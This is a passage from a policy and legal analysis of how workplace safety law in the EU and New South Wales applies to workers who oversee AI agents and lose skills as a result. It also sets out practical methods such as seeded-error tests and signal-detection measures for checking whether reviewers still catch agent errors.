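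However, the criticism goes too far as a description of employers' duties. The Framework Directive defines prevention as measures taken or planned "at all stages of work", and it requires employers to stay alert to the need to adjust those measures as circumstances change. Norwegian employers must assess the working environment when they plan and carry out changes, and review their safety work to make sure it functions. The Swedish Act requires employers to investigate risks continuously. An employer who files the accounts department's assessment in January and never reviews it is breaking these rules, regardless of what the agent does.

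The remaining criticism is practical and concerns when to review a risk assessment. Employers tend to do so after an accident or a visible change, such as a new machine, but deskilling may produce neither. The clerk's reviews get a little quicker each month, the trainee still hasn't reconciled a ledger, and nothing prompts anyone to reopen the assessment. Sweden's duty of continuous investigation handles this better than a duty that depends on noticing a change. Elsewhere, a representative could ask the employer to treat the passing of time as a change in circumstances, since a year without practice alters what people can do. That seems a fair reading of the directive, though it stretches how the directive is usually applied.

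As another defence, the employer might cite the directive's provision allowing member states to limit responsibility for events caused by "unusual and unforeseeable circumstances" beyond the employer's control. Even if the agent's exact mistake was unforeseeable, the employer could hardly say the same of a supervisor missing it, because researchers have reported for decades that people who supervise reliable automation miss its failures.

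The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, thinks the existing duties apply. In a March opinion, the EESC (2026) warned that AI without proper safeguards could bring heavier workloads, less autonomy and new forms of stress from constant monitoring or opaque automated decisions. It insisted that these risks "fall squarely within employers' duties" under EU safety law. Aisha's representative could quote this almost unchanged, but Tom's could not, because the list doesn't mention deskilling and much of it concerns software that manages people.

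A year earlier, the EESC's *Health and safety at work* (2025) had warned that workers could lose their autonomy and their ability to do professional tasks. It cited case studies in which people who relied too much on automation lost skills they had built up. However, it recommended digital skills training to protect against deskilling, and the same passage described the lost skills as no longer necessary. Training the clerk to write better instructions for her agent might satisfy that recommendation while her bookkeeping got worse. The opinion also linked AI to the Framework Directive's requirement for safety training when equipment changes. That requirement is more useful to a representative because it is already binding.

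In the same opinion, the committee asked the European Commission to propose legislation on psychosocial risks and called for explicit guidance on how existing law applies to AI at work. These requests are consistent with the later claim that employers already have the duty, because a duty to ensure health "in every aspect related to the work" can cover an agent and still leave a safety officer unsure what to do about it. Some lawmakers have responded with rules specifically for AI, such as the EU's AI Act and the New South Wales law on digital work systems. Committee members voted 149 to 99 for the 2025 opinion. The committee's opinions are only advisory, so a representative who wants to hold an employer to a duty should cite the directive's articles as written into the employer's national law.

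## Applying the rules written for AI at work

General safety duties seldom specify what an employer must do about an AI agent, but lawmakers in New South Wales and the European Union have written more specific rules. The New South Wales Act is a safety law that explicitly mentions AI. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems as products, but it also requires some employers to have competent people oversee them. A worker representative might hope that one of these laws covers an accounts clerk who no longer understands what her agent does.

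### Work allocation in New South Wales

The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 grew out of concern about gig work and warehouses. In 2022, a committee of the state's parliament recommended that safety law address work allocated by software. In *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025*, a speech during the debate on the bill, government MP Warren (2026) quoted a food delivery driver who said that algorithms judged every route and threatened to drop drivers who fell behind.

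The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which includes an AI agent. An earlier draft also listed software. Lawmakers deleted the word to address concerns that it would cover email and messaging systems, according to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, a briefing by the law firm Mallesons.

SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator, summarises the new duties in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. A new paragraph in section 19, which contains the employer's primary duty, makes clear that employers must protect workers from risks arising from the "use" of digital work systems. A new section 21A deals only with the allocation of work. Both duties require employers to do what is reasonably practicable. Section 21A also requires them to consider four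 risks, which Ashurst's *Australia's first specific safety laws* lists as unlawful discrimination and excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics and monitoring.

Deskilling is not among the four. The section is also based on the assumption that software gives work to people. When the clerk asks her agent to sort out a supplier's complaint, she is giving work to the software, and it would be unnatural to describe that as the agent allocating work to her.

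But agents also create work for people. Aisha, the software engineer, has to review 250 changes a day produced by a group of agents. The *NSW Government Bulletin* (2026) from Holding Redlich, another law firm, interprets "allocation" broadly enough to include how much time a worker has for a task. On that reading, the agents arguably allocate Aisha's reviews, and her employer would have to consider whether the workload is excessive. The bulletin adds that an employer who can't show that it assessed the four risks may be in breach even if nobody has been injured.

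Her employer could reply that her manager sets the pace, not the agents. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) partly answers this. It requires employers to consider the risks of allocating work "by or using" a digital work system, which would include a manager who uses one to hand out reviews. The stricter duty to keep workers safe covers only allocation "by" the system. Ashurst's summary of the final Act repeats this wording.

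Section 21A is much less useful to Maria, the claims assessor who can no longer value a flood claim, because nobody is overworking or tracking her. Her representative would do better to rely on the amended primary duty, because an insurer that gives every assessment to an AI agent is using a digital work system, regardless of who allocates the work. The representative would still have to connect that use to Maria's health. Neither change helps Tom, who is content without his payroll skills, unless losing them could harm his health or a colleague's.

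The new provisions also do not cover the pharmacy customer who took the wrong dose. Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty* explains that the government narrowed section 21A from "any person" to workers when it introduced the bill in November 2025, so the customer would have to rely on the pharmacy's older duty to people outside its workforce.

The Act therefore adds little on deskilling to existing law. The state's treasurer told parliament that it was meant to "put beyond doubt" that safety law covers digital systems, and Mallesons reports that many commentators thought section 19 already covered them. Removing the doubt still helps, because an insurer could no longer tell an inspector that its AI claims agent is purely an IT matter.

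#### Whether the technology is a separate hazard

The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, which represents the safety profession, opposed the bill. Its chair argues in the institute's *CALLS FOR NSW GOVERNMENT TO RETHINK NEW DIGITAL SAFETY LAWS FOR WORKPLACES* (2026) that a driver with an impossible target is just as tired whether a manager or an algorithm set it. On this view, the hazard is bad work design, and a law aimed at technology does not address the cause.

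That is convincing about targets but fits deskilling less well, because handing a task to software can have a different effect from handing it to a person. If the clerk passed all her reconciliations to a colleague, the colleague would gain the practice she lost, and the department would still have someone who could find a wrong payment. If she passes them to an agent, the department may have nobody who can. A safety officer can agree with the institute that the remedy lies in work design and still want to know whether a person or an agent has taken over the task.

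Some supporters of the Act want more than protection from illness. Pekarek and Healy (2026), in *Digitisation, not dehumanisation*, link dignity at work to being able to use skill and judgement, which is what Tom has lost. But they treat safety as the legal means to that wider aim, and suggest that a more ambitious federal reform would put "digital dignity" into employment law. A representative could use their argument to press for such a reform, but not to show that Tom's employer has broken current law.

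#### When the duties start

The new duties do not appear to have been in force in early December 2026, although employers have received conflicting advice about them. The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but the only provisions that started that day were those allowing SafeWork NSW to prepare guidelines on how union officials may inspect digital systems.

Holding Redlich's February briefing, *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026), said that the government could start the employers' duties at any time and that only the inspection powers had to wait for the guidelines. Lander & Rogers' *NSW's new digital work systems laws* (2026) told employers that the key amendments would start at least a month after SafeWork NSW, the regulator, finalised the guidelines. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* agrees with Lander & Rogers, stating that all the remaining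 provisions will begin on a date the government announces, at least one month after the guidelines come out.

Holding Redlich may still be right about what the Act strictly allows. Hamilton Locke also describes the guidelines as a legal condition for using the inspection powers, and says only that the employers' duties are likely to follow them. The disagreement makes no practical difference for now, because SafeWork NSW does not appear to have issued any guidelines and the government does not appear to have announced a date.

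The guidelines may also leave an "excessive" workload undefined, because the Act requires guidelines only about inspection. *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026), written for the employers' group Business NSW, calls for clear definitions in them. Mallesons suggests that employers start with existing codes of practice on psychosocial hazards and fatigue.

Until the new duties start, a representative in New South Wales has to rely on the existing primary duty and the regulations on psychosocial risk, with help from Safe Work Australia's national guidance. According to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*, the agency tells employers to manage the risks of AI as they would any other, and warns that even a routine update from a software provider may change those risks. It also warns that automating routine tasks can leave people with a larger share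 of complex ones, which can tire them. This fatigue is a separate problem from the lost practice that worried Bainbridge.

The Act may be repealed or changed. Mallesons reports that the state's opposition parties have promised to repeal it if they win the next election, due in March 2027. The state government must also review it if the national model laws come to cover the same matters. A review of those model laws, published in October 2026, called for a national AI strategy that would address work intensity and reduced worker control, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU). "Reduced worker control" describes the clerk's problem more closely than anything in section 21A does. As well as a strategy, the unions want a regulator with the power to enforce protections on AI at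 work, and *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that they asked senators for one in November.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules about the people who supervise AI. Its broadest rule on staff, Article 4, has applied since February 2025. In its original form, it requires companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". The requirement covers ordinary office agents as well as dangerous systems.

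However, AI literacy is different from skill in the underlying work. The Act defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. A course warning the accounts trainee that agents sometimes look up the wrong delivery would count towards AI literacy, even though he might still be unable to reconcile a ledger afterwards.

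Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Vendors must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must have abilities that come close to defining operational control: understanding the system's limits, spotting malfunctions, interpreting its output, disregarding or reversing that output, and stopping the system safely.

The article names automation bias and requires vendors to enable overseers to stay aware of it. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review showed that awareness is a weak protection. A vendor would protect the overseer better by showing her the delivery note before the agent's answer than by warning her about over-reliance.

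Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems, including employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This comes closer to protecting oversight capacity than any of the general safety laws. The overseer must be competent whether or not she feels stressed, and whether an error would hurt her, a colleague or a member of the public.

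Article 26 does not specify how to measure competence or how often to check it. An employer might point to a certificate that the overseer earned ten years ago. The overseer's representative could answer that the article refers to people who *have* the competence, so they should still have it when they do the job. That reading is sensible, but the employer could still dispute what counts as proof.

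#### Which systems count as high-risk

Most office agents fall outside Articles 14 and 26, which cover high-risk systems. These are mainly systems intended for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and ambulance dispatch, and AI in certain regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices.

The list does not include agents that settle suppliers' invoices or coding agents like Aisha's. It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not handling flood claims, so Maria's insurer has no duty under Article 26 to keep her competent. The agent that prepares labels in Daniel's pharmacy would probably count only if it were a medical device that needed outside approval. Even a system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, poses no significant risk and does not profile people.

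The list does include AI that decides on promotions or evaluates staff. If the clerk's firm used AI to judge her performance, Article 26 would require a competent person to oversee that system, but it does not require one for the agent she supervises herself.

#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital rules. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Commission wanted to delay them because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

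In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, agreed that Articles 14 and 26 would apply from new dates, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so an employer may be able to keep using an older system without meeting Article 26.

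The Commission also proposed to weaken Article 4 by dropping employers' duty to ensure AI literacy. Member states and the Commission would instead encourage employers to promote it. The EU's data protection authorities objected. Anyone who relies on Article 4 should quote the Act as amended, not the 2024 text.

Given these dates, a representative in December 2026 can cite Article 26 as a good description of competent oversight but can't yet hold an employer to it.

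### Combining the AI Act with safety procedures

An ambulance service might use an AI system to rank emergency calls, which is one of the listed uses. Article 26 of the AI Act will require the service to assign oversight of the system to a dispatcher who is competent to overrule it. She may be excellent at first, after years of ranking calls herself. Over the next two years she may rank very few, and the Act has no procedure for checking whether she has got worse.

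Safety law has procedures for this sort of gradual change, including the Framework Directive's duties to reassess risks and repeat training. Employers must also consult workers about what new technology will mean for their safety and health. The AI Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Consultation is more useful here, because the dispatchers may be the first to know which calls they no longer feel able to judge.

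The AI Act in turn covers a gap in the directive, whose training duty may not require dispatchers to practise ranking calls to protect patients. Under Article 14 of the Act, oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the article does not limit this to workers. The ambulance service could therefore use the AI Act to determine which skills dispatchers need, and its own safety procedures to maintain those skills.

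The two laws remain separate, however. Letting a dispatcher's judgement get rusty would not breach the directive just because it would breach Article 26, and a country may have different inspectors enforce the two laws. But the AI Act allows member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so a national government could link the two sets of duties in its own safety law.

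Employers whose agents are not high-risk can still use Article 26's wording. The accounts department could ask whether the clerk has the competence, training, authority and support to oversee payments. She may have full authority to reject any of them, but with 300 to approve before lunch, she lacks support because she has too little time to check them.

### Whether oversight belongs in safety law

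Some employers and specialists would prefer to leave oversight to product regulation because the vendor decides what the clerk sees. If the approval screen hides the date of the delivery note, training the clerk won't make up for it. The vendor can correct the screen once for thousands of customers, while employers often can't correct it at all. Holding Redlich acknowledges that many government agencies have little ability to modify the systems they buy.

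Product rules can't deal with everything that weakens oversight. The vendor doesn't know that a clerk's manager has doubled the number of approvals she handles, or that nobody in the department has reconciled a ledger since March. An agent that is safe in a firm with two skilled reviewers might be dangerous in one with a single exhausted reviewer. Holding Redlich says that an employer in New South Wales can't pass its safety duty to a supplier. The minister who introduced the Act told parliament that harm comes from how digital systems are "designed, deployed and managed in practice", and the employer does much of the deploying and managing.

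In some jobs, professional regulators are better placed than general safety inspectors to set standards. A pharmacy regulator knows which dosing errors a pharmacist ought to catch, whereas a safety inspector probably doesn't. Aviation authorities already have rules to keep pilots in practice. A competing standard from a safety inspector would be wasteful, and possibly dangerous, in either job.

But professional rules often put the most responsibility on the licence holder, and Daniel doesn't decide how many labels he has to approve in an hour. If the pharmacy sets an impossible pace, a duty to stay competent won't give him more time. Many workers who supervise agents, such as accounts clerks and payroll staff, also have no professional regulator.

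The most workable division seems to be that professional bodies, where they exist, set the standard of skill, and product rules make vendors show people what they need to check. Safety law can then deal with workload, staffing and practice, which the employer controls, where a failure could injure someone or make them ill. If an agent's mistakes would cost only money, the objection is right, and oversight should stay with auditors and contracts.

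### The proposed EU Quality Jobs Act

The EU already has one employment law that applies safety duties to algorithms, the Platform Work Directive. Hamilton Locke notes that it requires digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps, to evaluate the risks, including psychosocial ones, of their automated monitoring and decision-making systems. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It doesn't cover the accounts clerk, whose employer is not a platform.

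A planned Quality Jobs Act could extend protection to other workplaces. The Commission began consulting unions and employers in December 2025 on subjects including AI at work and occupational safety and health, and aimed to propose the act by the end of 2026. EU law requires it to consult them in two stages before proposing legislation on working conditions.

The European Trade Union Confederation wants binding rules, including a directive on psychosocial risks and a guarantee that humans stay in control when employers use AI. BusinessEurope, the largest employers' federation, opposes new legislation and argues that existing laws, such as the AI Act and the safety directives, already cover the problem. This argument is reasonable for general safety duties, which can apply when an agent makes the worker overseeing it ill. It is less convincing for the AI Act, because the Act's oversight rules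 exclude most office agents.

The debate has mainly concerned software that manages people, so a union victory would not necessarily protect anyone's skills. A right to challenge an algorithm's decision about her shifts would not make the clerk better at finding a wrong payment. To help her, unions would have to ask for something more specific, such as a duty for employers to assess how delegating tasks to AI affects workers' skills. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree to it, and if it were a directive, member states would need time to write it into national law.

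## Assessing the risk in a workplace

Among the risks that Safe Work Australia tells employers to look for are jobs in which more of the work consists of reviewing AI output. That describes Maria's job at the insurer well. It doesn't help her employer find out whether she can still value a flood claim, or whether she would notice if the agent valued one wrongly. For that, the employer needs more specific steps:

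1. List the tasks that people delegate to an agent.
2. Mark those where a person has to catch the agent's errors or take over from it.
3. Identify who faces the risk, including beginners.
4. Measure skill and error detection before the agent goes into full use.
5. Repeat the measurements.
6. Decide in advance which result will trigger action.

### Listing tasks, hazards and people

The people who do the work have to supply the task list, because managers may not know what their staff delegate to agents. A clerk in the accounts department might list settling suppliers' complaints, chasing late payers and drafting the monthly report. For each task, a safety officer can ask who would suffer if the agent made a mistake that nobody noticed, and what would happen if the agent stopped working for a week. A clumsy monthly report would hurt nobody, so the skill of writing one can fade. Daniel's pharmacy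 labelling needs to be marked on the list because a wrong dose can injure a customer. Tom's payroll work may need to be marked too, because somebody has to take over if the agent fails on the day before payday.

People easily overlook harms that build up slowly, so a ready-made list of hazards helps. La Malfa and colleagues provide one in their 8,356 imagined scenarios, 21.3% of which they class as capability erosion. Most of these (17.0% of all scenarios) involve a loss of decision-making and oversight, in which workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces.

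These percentages don't belong in the likelihood column of a risk assessment. They are based on scenarios written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked it for up to five per task, and another model or prompt might have produced a different mix. The 45 workers who found the scenarios plausible rated their usefulness lower, at 3.70 out of 5. A safety officer can go through the scenarios for a job and cross out the ones that don't fit.

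The severity labels need even more care. The model rated 79% of the capability-erosion scenarios as "limited" in severity, but rated 88% of the scenarios about agents' erroneous actions as "high" or "critical". An employer who sorted the list by severity would put most capability-erosion scenarios near the bottom. But both kinds of scenario can contribute to the same accident. The agent in Daniel's pharmacy printed the wrong dose, and the customer took it because Daniel missed the error. It makes more sense to assess each serious agent error together with the person who is supposed to catch it.

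*AI WHS Scorecard* (Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues, 2021), an older Australian tool, takes a similar approach to listing hazards. It matches risks from AI with examples and leaves employers to rate the consequence and likelihood of each. One row covers automation that leaves workers with the remaining tasks and gradually deskills them. In another, a plant runs for six months without an incident and then stops training new employees to use protective equipment. In a third, staff stop doing random inspections because a maintenance system has predicted no faults, and a machine breaks down and injures someone. These examples show a human check disappearing without anyone deciding that it was unnecessary.

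The published version of the scorecard rates progressive deskilling as "almost certain" with "negligible" consequences, but those ratings only show how to fill in the form. An employer who copied them would not be assessing its own workplace. The scorecard contains no test of skill or error detection, so the employer has to get evidence for its ratings elsewhere.

When identifying who faces the risk, a safety officer should include trainees, colleagues who cover for absent staff, and anyone outside the firm whom a missed error could injure. Trainees have no earlier skill level to measure against, so their employer could compare them with previous trainees at the same stage or with what the job requires.

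The officer should also record how much authority each reviewer has. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) lists workers who have limited power to override a system, and workers who are legally responsible for decisions they can't control or explain. If the clerk can find a wrong payment but needs a manager's permission to stop it, a test of her bookkeeping will overstate how well the safeguard works.

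### What each measure can detect

Questionnaires are the usual way to assess psychosocial risk. Two well-known ones are the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ) and the Job Content Questionnaire, which grew out of Karasek's model. Both ask people whether their work lets them use their skills, learn new things and influence decisions. COPSOQ can also measure stress and burnout, so it could pick up the exhaustion of Aisha, the engineer with 250 changes a day to review, which a test of her error detection would miss.

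A questionnaire records how people perceive their work, which may not match how well they can do it. Tom likes his job and might report that it uses his skills well, although he can no longer calculate a part-timer's holiday pay. A bored pharmacist might report that the job makes poor use of their skills and still get every dose right.

An unaided test measures skill more directly. Maria could value ten old flood claims without the agent, and her employer could score her accuracy and time. She should have the manuals and price lists she would have in a real breakdown, since her job doesn't require her to memorize prices. But she will know she is being tested, so she will probably concentrate harder than usual, and she won't have the agent's answer to anchor her judgment. Daniel would have passed an unaided test on the morning he approved the wrong label, so a pass doesn't show that a worker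 will catch errors when using the agent.

A seeded-error test is closer to ordinary work. The employer places known errors among the agent's outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Someone has to intercept every planted error the reviewers miss, because one that reached a customer could cause an injury.

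Planted errors need to resemble the errors the agent makes. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that use the right tool with the wrong settings or misreport what the tool returned. In the accounts department, a realistic planted error would be a report that the agent had checked June's delivery when it had opened May's. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people took fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy, so the planted report should be as polished as the rest. The test still covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and it doesn't show why a reviewer missed one.

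Review times and override rates, which software often records automatically, are hard to interpret and are poor substitutes for a proper test. A four-second review could reflect expertise or inattention, and a ten-minute review could include time away from the desk. Override rates depend on the agent as well as the reviewer. If reviewers used to correct 34 decisions a week and now correct 17, the agent may be making half as many errors, or the reviewers may be catching half as many. A sudden change in either figure is still a reason to run a test.

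### A worked example from health insurance

Imagine that a health insurer's agent drafts 1,000 decisions a week on whether to pay for treatment, and that 4% of them are wrong. Human reviewers therefore have 40 errors to find. During the agent's trial period the insurer plants 100 more errors, spread over ten weeks, and the reviewers catch 85. If they do equally well with real errors, the number they miss each week is:

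*missed errors = decisions × agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss*

That gives 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.15, or 6 missed errors a week. Six months later, the insurer plants another 100 errors and the reviewers catch 60. At that rate they miss 16 real errors a week, although the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

The vendor then releases a new agent that makes half as many errors. The reviewers still miss 40% of them, so 8 wrong decisions a week get through, more than at the start. An insurer that tracked only the agent's accuracy would wrongly conclude that its customers were safer than ever. The agent's error rate would have to fall to 1.5% to bring missed errors back down to 6 a week.

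| | Planted errors caught | Real errors a week | Real errors missed a week (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85 of 100 | 40 | 6 (4 to 9) |
| Six months later | 60 of 100 | 40 | 16 (12 to 20) |
| After the agent improves | 60 of 100, assuming no change | 20 | 8 (6 to 10) |

The confidence intervals allow for luck in which errors the reviewers caught. The true catch rate was probably between 77% and 91% in the first test and between 50% and 69% in the second, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 6 to 8 missed errors a week is much less certain, because the true change could be anything from about one fewer to five more. The insurer can be confident that its reviewers have got worse, but less confident that customers are worse off than when the agent arrived.

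With only 20 planted errors in each test, the same percentages would mean 17 catches followed by 12, and even the reviewers' decline could be due to chance. Planting all 100 errors in one week would more than triple the usual number of errors reviewers face, and people notice errors more readily when errors are common. Planting ten a week disturbs the work much less.

The intervals also assume that the insurer knows the agent's error rate exactly. To estimate it, skilled staff would have to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's drafts. If they found 12 errors in 300 cases, the true rate could be from 2.3% to 6.9%, or between 23 and 69 errors a week. The weekly totals in the table are therefore less certain than the intervals suggest, but the rise in the share missed, from 15% to 40%, doesn't depend on this estimate. An insurer that has let all its skilled staff lose practice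 may have nobody left who can do this audit.

The insurer should also sort the errors by how they harm people. A wrong refusal can delay someone's treatment, while a wrong approval usually costs only money. If most of the extra missed errors are wrong approvals, they are more a matter for the insurer's auditors than for its safety officer.

#### Allowing for false alarms

The insurer also has to count how often reviewers query correct decisions, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 100 planted errors. At 15 minutes each, 48 such false alarms a week take up 12 hours of work. They also make some patients wait longer for treatment that the agent had rightly approved.

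Counting false alarms can also help show why reviewers catch fewer errors. In the table, reviewers initially query 48 of the 960 correct decisions each week, or 5%.

| What might have happened | Real errors caught, out of 40 | Correct decisions queried, out of 960 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 34 | 48 |
| Reviewers trust the agent more but can judge as well as before | 24 | 7 |
| They skip about three files in ten | 24 | 34 |
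| They have become worse at telling right from wrong | 24 | 48 |

The figure of 7 comes from signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell errors from correct decisions from their readiness to raise an alarm. The measure of that ability is *d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*, where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. At the start, the reviewers catch 85% of errors and raise false alarms on 5% of correct decisions, so *d′* is 1.04 − (−1.64), or 2.68. If they later catch only 60% of errors but raise false alarms on about 0.8% of correct decisions, *d′* is still 2.68, so they have become more trusting but can tell errors from correct decisions as well as before. If they catch 60% and still raise false alarms on 5%, *d′* falls to 1.90, which means that this ability has declined.

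Skipped files complicate this, because they lower *d′* even when a reviewer judges the files she reads well. Real results will also mix these patterns. An unaided test is the better way to find out whether reviewers have lost skill, and false alarms can help in deciding whether to run one.

### Baselines, repetition and triggers

The employer can give the unaided test before introducing the agent, while people still do the whole job. A seeded-error test has to wait for the trial period because reviewers need the agent's work to check. Reviewers are often suspicious of a new tool, so their first result may be better than they could sustain.

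*How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research institute, sets out a timetable that these tests could follow. It recommends an impact assessment when an organisation decides what an AI system is for, a safety stress test before deployment, a risk assessment at deployment and monitoring afterwards. The monitoring mostly covers the system, such as declines in its performance or incidents of harmful output. An employer could add workers' test results at the same points.

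The institute also says that when an organisation stops using the system, it should train workers for whatever replaces it, which may be a manual procedure. Unaided tests would show in advance how much training they would need. The department can drop its agent next week if the accounts clerk scores 9 out of 10 on old reconciliations, but not if she scores 3.

Repeating the tests matters because a single assessment goes out of date quickly. *IA et santé au travail* (2026), published in September by Anact, the French agency for improving working conditions, argues that the established categories of psychosocial risk still fit AI but that periodic, retrospective assessments are no longer enough. Because updates, data and people's habits keep changing, Anact wants prevention to be continuous and forward-looking. Safe Work Australia is more specific about timing, telling employers to review their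 safety measures before a change, such as a software update, that may bring new risks. A health and safety representative can also request a review on reasonable grounds.

Gradual loss of skill involves no single event that would prompt a test, so the employer should also schedule tests at regular intervals. Nobody knows the right interval for people who work with office agents. The Polish endoscopists' unaided results fell within three months, though the cause is uncertain, so quarterly tests are a sensible start for tasks where an error could injure someone. If results hold steady for a year, the employer can test less often.

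The employer should base the level that triggers action on the harm, and should set it before seeing any results, because a bad result is easy to explain away as an unusual month. Say the health insurer, after consulting its staff, decides that it can't accept more than 10 missed errors a week. With 40 errors to find each week, reviewers have to catch at least 75%. If an update doubled the agent's error rate to 8%, there would be 80 errors, and reviewers would have to catch at least 87.5% to stay within the limit. A catch rate that was once high enough may therefore become too low, even if the reviewers haven't changed.

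Small tests are more likely to set off such triggers by chance. A team that really catches 85% of errors would score below 75% in about one test in fifteen with 20 planted errors, but in well under 1% of tests with 100. Where the potential harm is severe, a false trigger does less damage than a missed problem. If a pharmacist misses a planted tenfold overdose, the pharmacy should look into it that day, without waiting for enough results to calculate an interval. It may find that he needs practice or more time for each label.

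### How an assessment can mislead

Many employers will start measuring too late to get a baseline. If the accounts department has used its agent since March, a score of 60% in December could mean that skills have declined steeply or that they were always at that level. Old audit records may show how many errors the clerks made when they did the work by hand. A branch that hasn't adopted the agent can provide a comparison, though its staff and customers may differ. If neither exists, the employer can still ask whether 60% is good enough for the job and use December's result as the baseline for next year.

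Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, especially if every planted invoice comes from the same invented supplier or arrives on the first Monday of the month. Catch rates then rise, but reviewers miss as many real errors as before. The employer can reduce the problem by copying past errors, varying them and planting them at irregular times. It should still tell staff that some errors are planted, but not which ones, because people who discover a secret test may feel tricked and stop cooperating.

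Targets distort behaviour in predictable ways. If the insurer pays a bonus for catching errors, reviewers will query more of the correct decisions too. A speed target encourages them to approve without reading, and a minimum override rate encourages pointless edits. If staff must pass an annual unaided test to keep their jobs, they will revise the week before and pass, and the test will measure what they can do after revising instead of what they can do on an ordinary day.

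### When monitoring becomes a hazard

Worker representatives have good reason to be wary of this measurement. An employer who starts by checking whether people can still catch errors could end up recording every second of every review. INRS, France's research institute for workplace safety, warns that constant surveillance can create psychosocial risks and shift responsibility onto the individual worker at the expense of collective measures, according to a summary of its work and Anact's. Safe Work Australia says that just knowing about surveillance can intensify work and cause fatigue. Monitoring can also stop people from adjusting their pace to a difficult case, which careful review requires.

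Employers may also use the data for other purposes. Safe Work Australia calls this "scope creep", in which legitimate monitoring becomes invasive or punitive. One example in the scorecard from Cebulla and colleagues is a tool meant to improve workflow that managers later use to penalise or fire people. Another is an employer who predicts workers' exhaustion but does nothing to prevent it. An insurer that tested its reviewers every quarter but never gave them more time would be doing much the same.

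This objection is strong against continuous tracking of individuals and much weaker against occasional tests of a team. Team results are also more reliable. If ten reviewers share the 100 planted errors, each sees only ten. A reviewer who catches six could have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, so her score is almost useless for judging her. The team's score is accurate enough to act on, so the employer can discard the names without losing much. However, a team average can hide one exhausted night-shift reviewer among nine rested colleagues. Comparing shifts would help to find such problems without ranking people, as long as the shifts are large enough.

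Some jobs require individual test results. An employer at a chemical plant needs to know whether the one operator on duty at night can read the gauges, and a department average won't show that. The employer can still limit the test to the skills that prevent injuries, give the operator her result first, and agree with her representative on who else will see it. She has less reason to hide a weakness if a poor result leads to paid practice rather than a warning.

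The employer should also assess the testing itself. Workers could complete COPSOQ or a similar questionnaire before the first test and again some months later, to check whether stress has risen or they feel less in control. In a department of four, a questionnaire can't be truly anonymous, so people may answer more honestly in a conversation led by the worker representative.

A small accounts department with a clerk and a trainee can't run a test with 100 planted errors, and for most accounts work it doesn't need to. For one morning each quarter, the two could reconcile last month's ledger without the agent, then try to find the agent's mistakes in a few old invoices. The results would be too rough for a confidence interval, but they would show whether the trainee has ever learned to match an invoice to a delivery note.

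## Choosing measures that preserve skill and oversight

An employer who finds that the accounts trainee has never learned to match an invoice to a delivery note will probably send him on a course. Urzí Brancati reports that companies in EU-OSHA's case studies of robotics and AI mostly responded to changes in workers' tasks and skills with training, worker involvement and open communication. These measures can help, but they rank low in the hierarchy of controls because the agent still does every reconciliation.

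Protective equipment normally comes last in the hierarchy of controls, but no such equipment can prevent a lapse of attention, so instruction comes last here.

Mitchell and colleagues compiled an inventory of measures in six groups: friction before an approval, decisions about what needs a person's approval, monitoring of reviewers, training and exercises, workload, and the design of the overseer's role. They assume that the agent will do the task, so the inventory starts below the top of the hierarchy. They took most of the measures from earlier research, much of it on simpler systems. They also propose two untested monitoring measures of their own, which track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise and whether the agent's writing becomes smoother as reviewers tire.

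The table ranks the main measures, strongest first.

| Measure | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the task with people | The trainee reconciles ledgers by hand for six months | Removes the agent's errors by definition, but people make their own |
| Limit what the agent can do | It cannot change a supplier's bank details | Proposed |
| Add automatic checks | Software blocks a payment if the order numbers differ | Tested on coding commands, with good results |
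| Have the worker answer first | Daniel writes down the dose before he sees the label | Tested, with mixed results |
| Ask about the agent's plan | "Which delivery does this assume?" | Tested on writing tasks, with good results |
| Group decisions and allow time | One screen shows all of a supplier's invoices | Proposed, with indirect support from coding |
| Schedule breaks and rotation | Nobody approves payments for more than an hour | Proposed, based on older research on attention |
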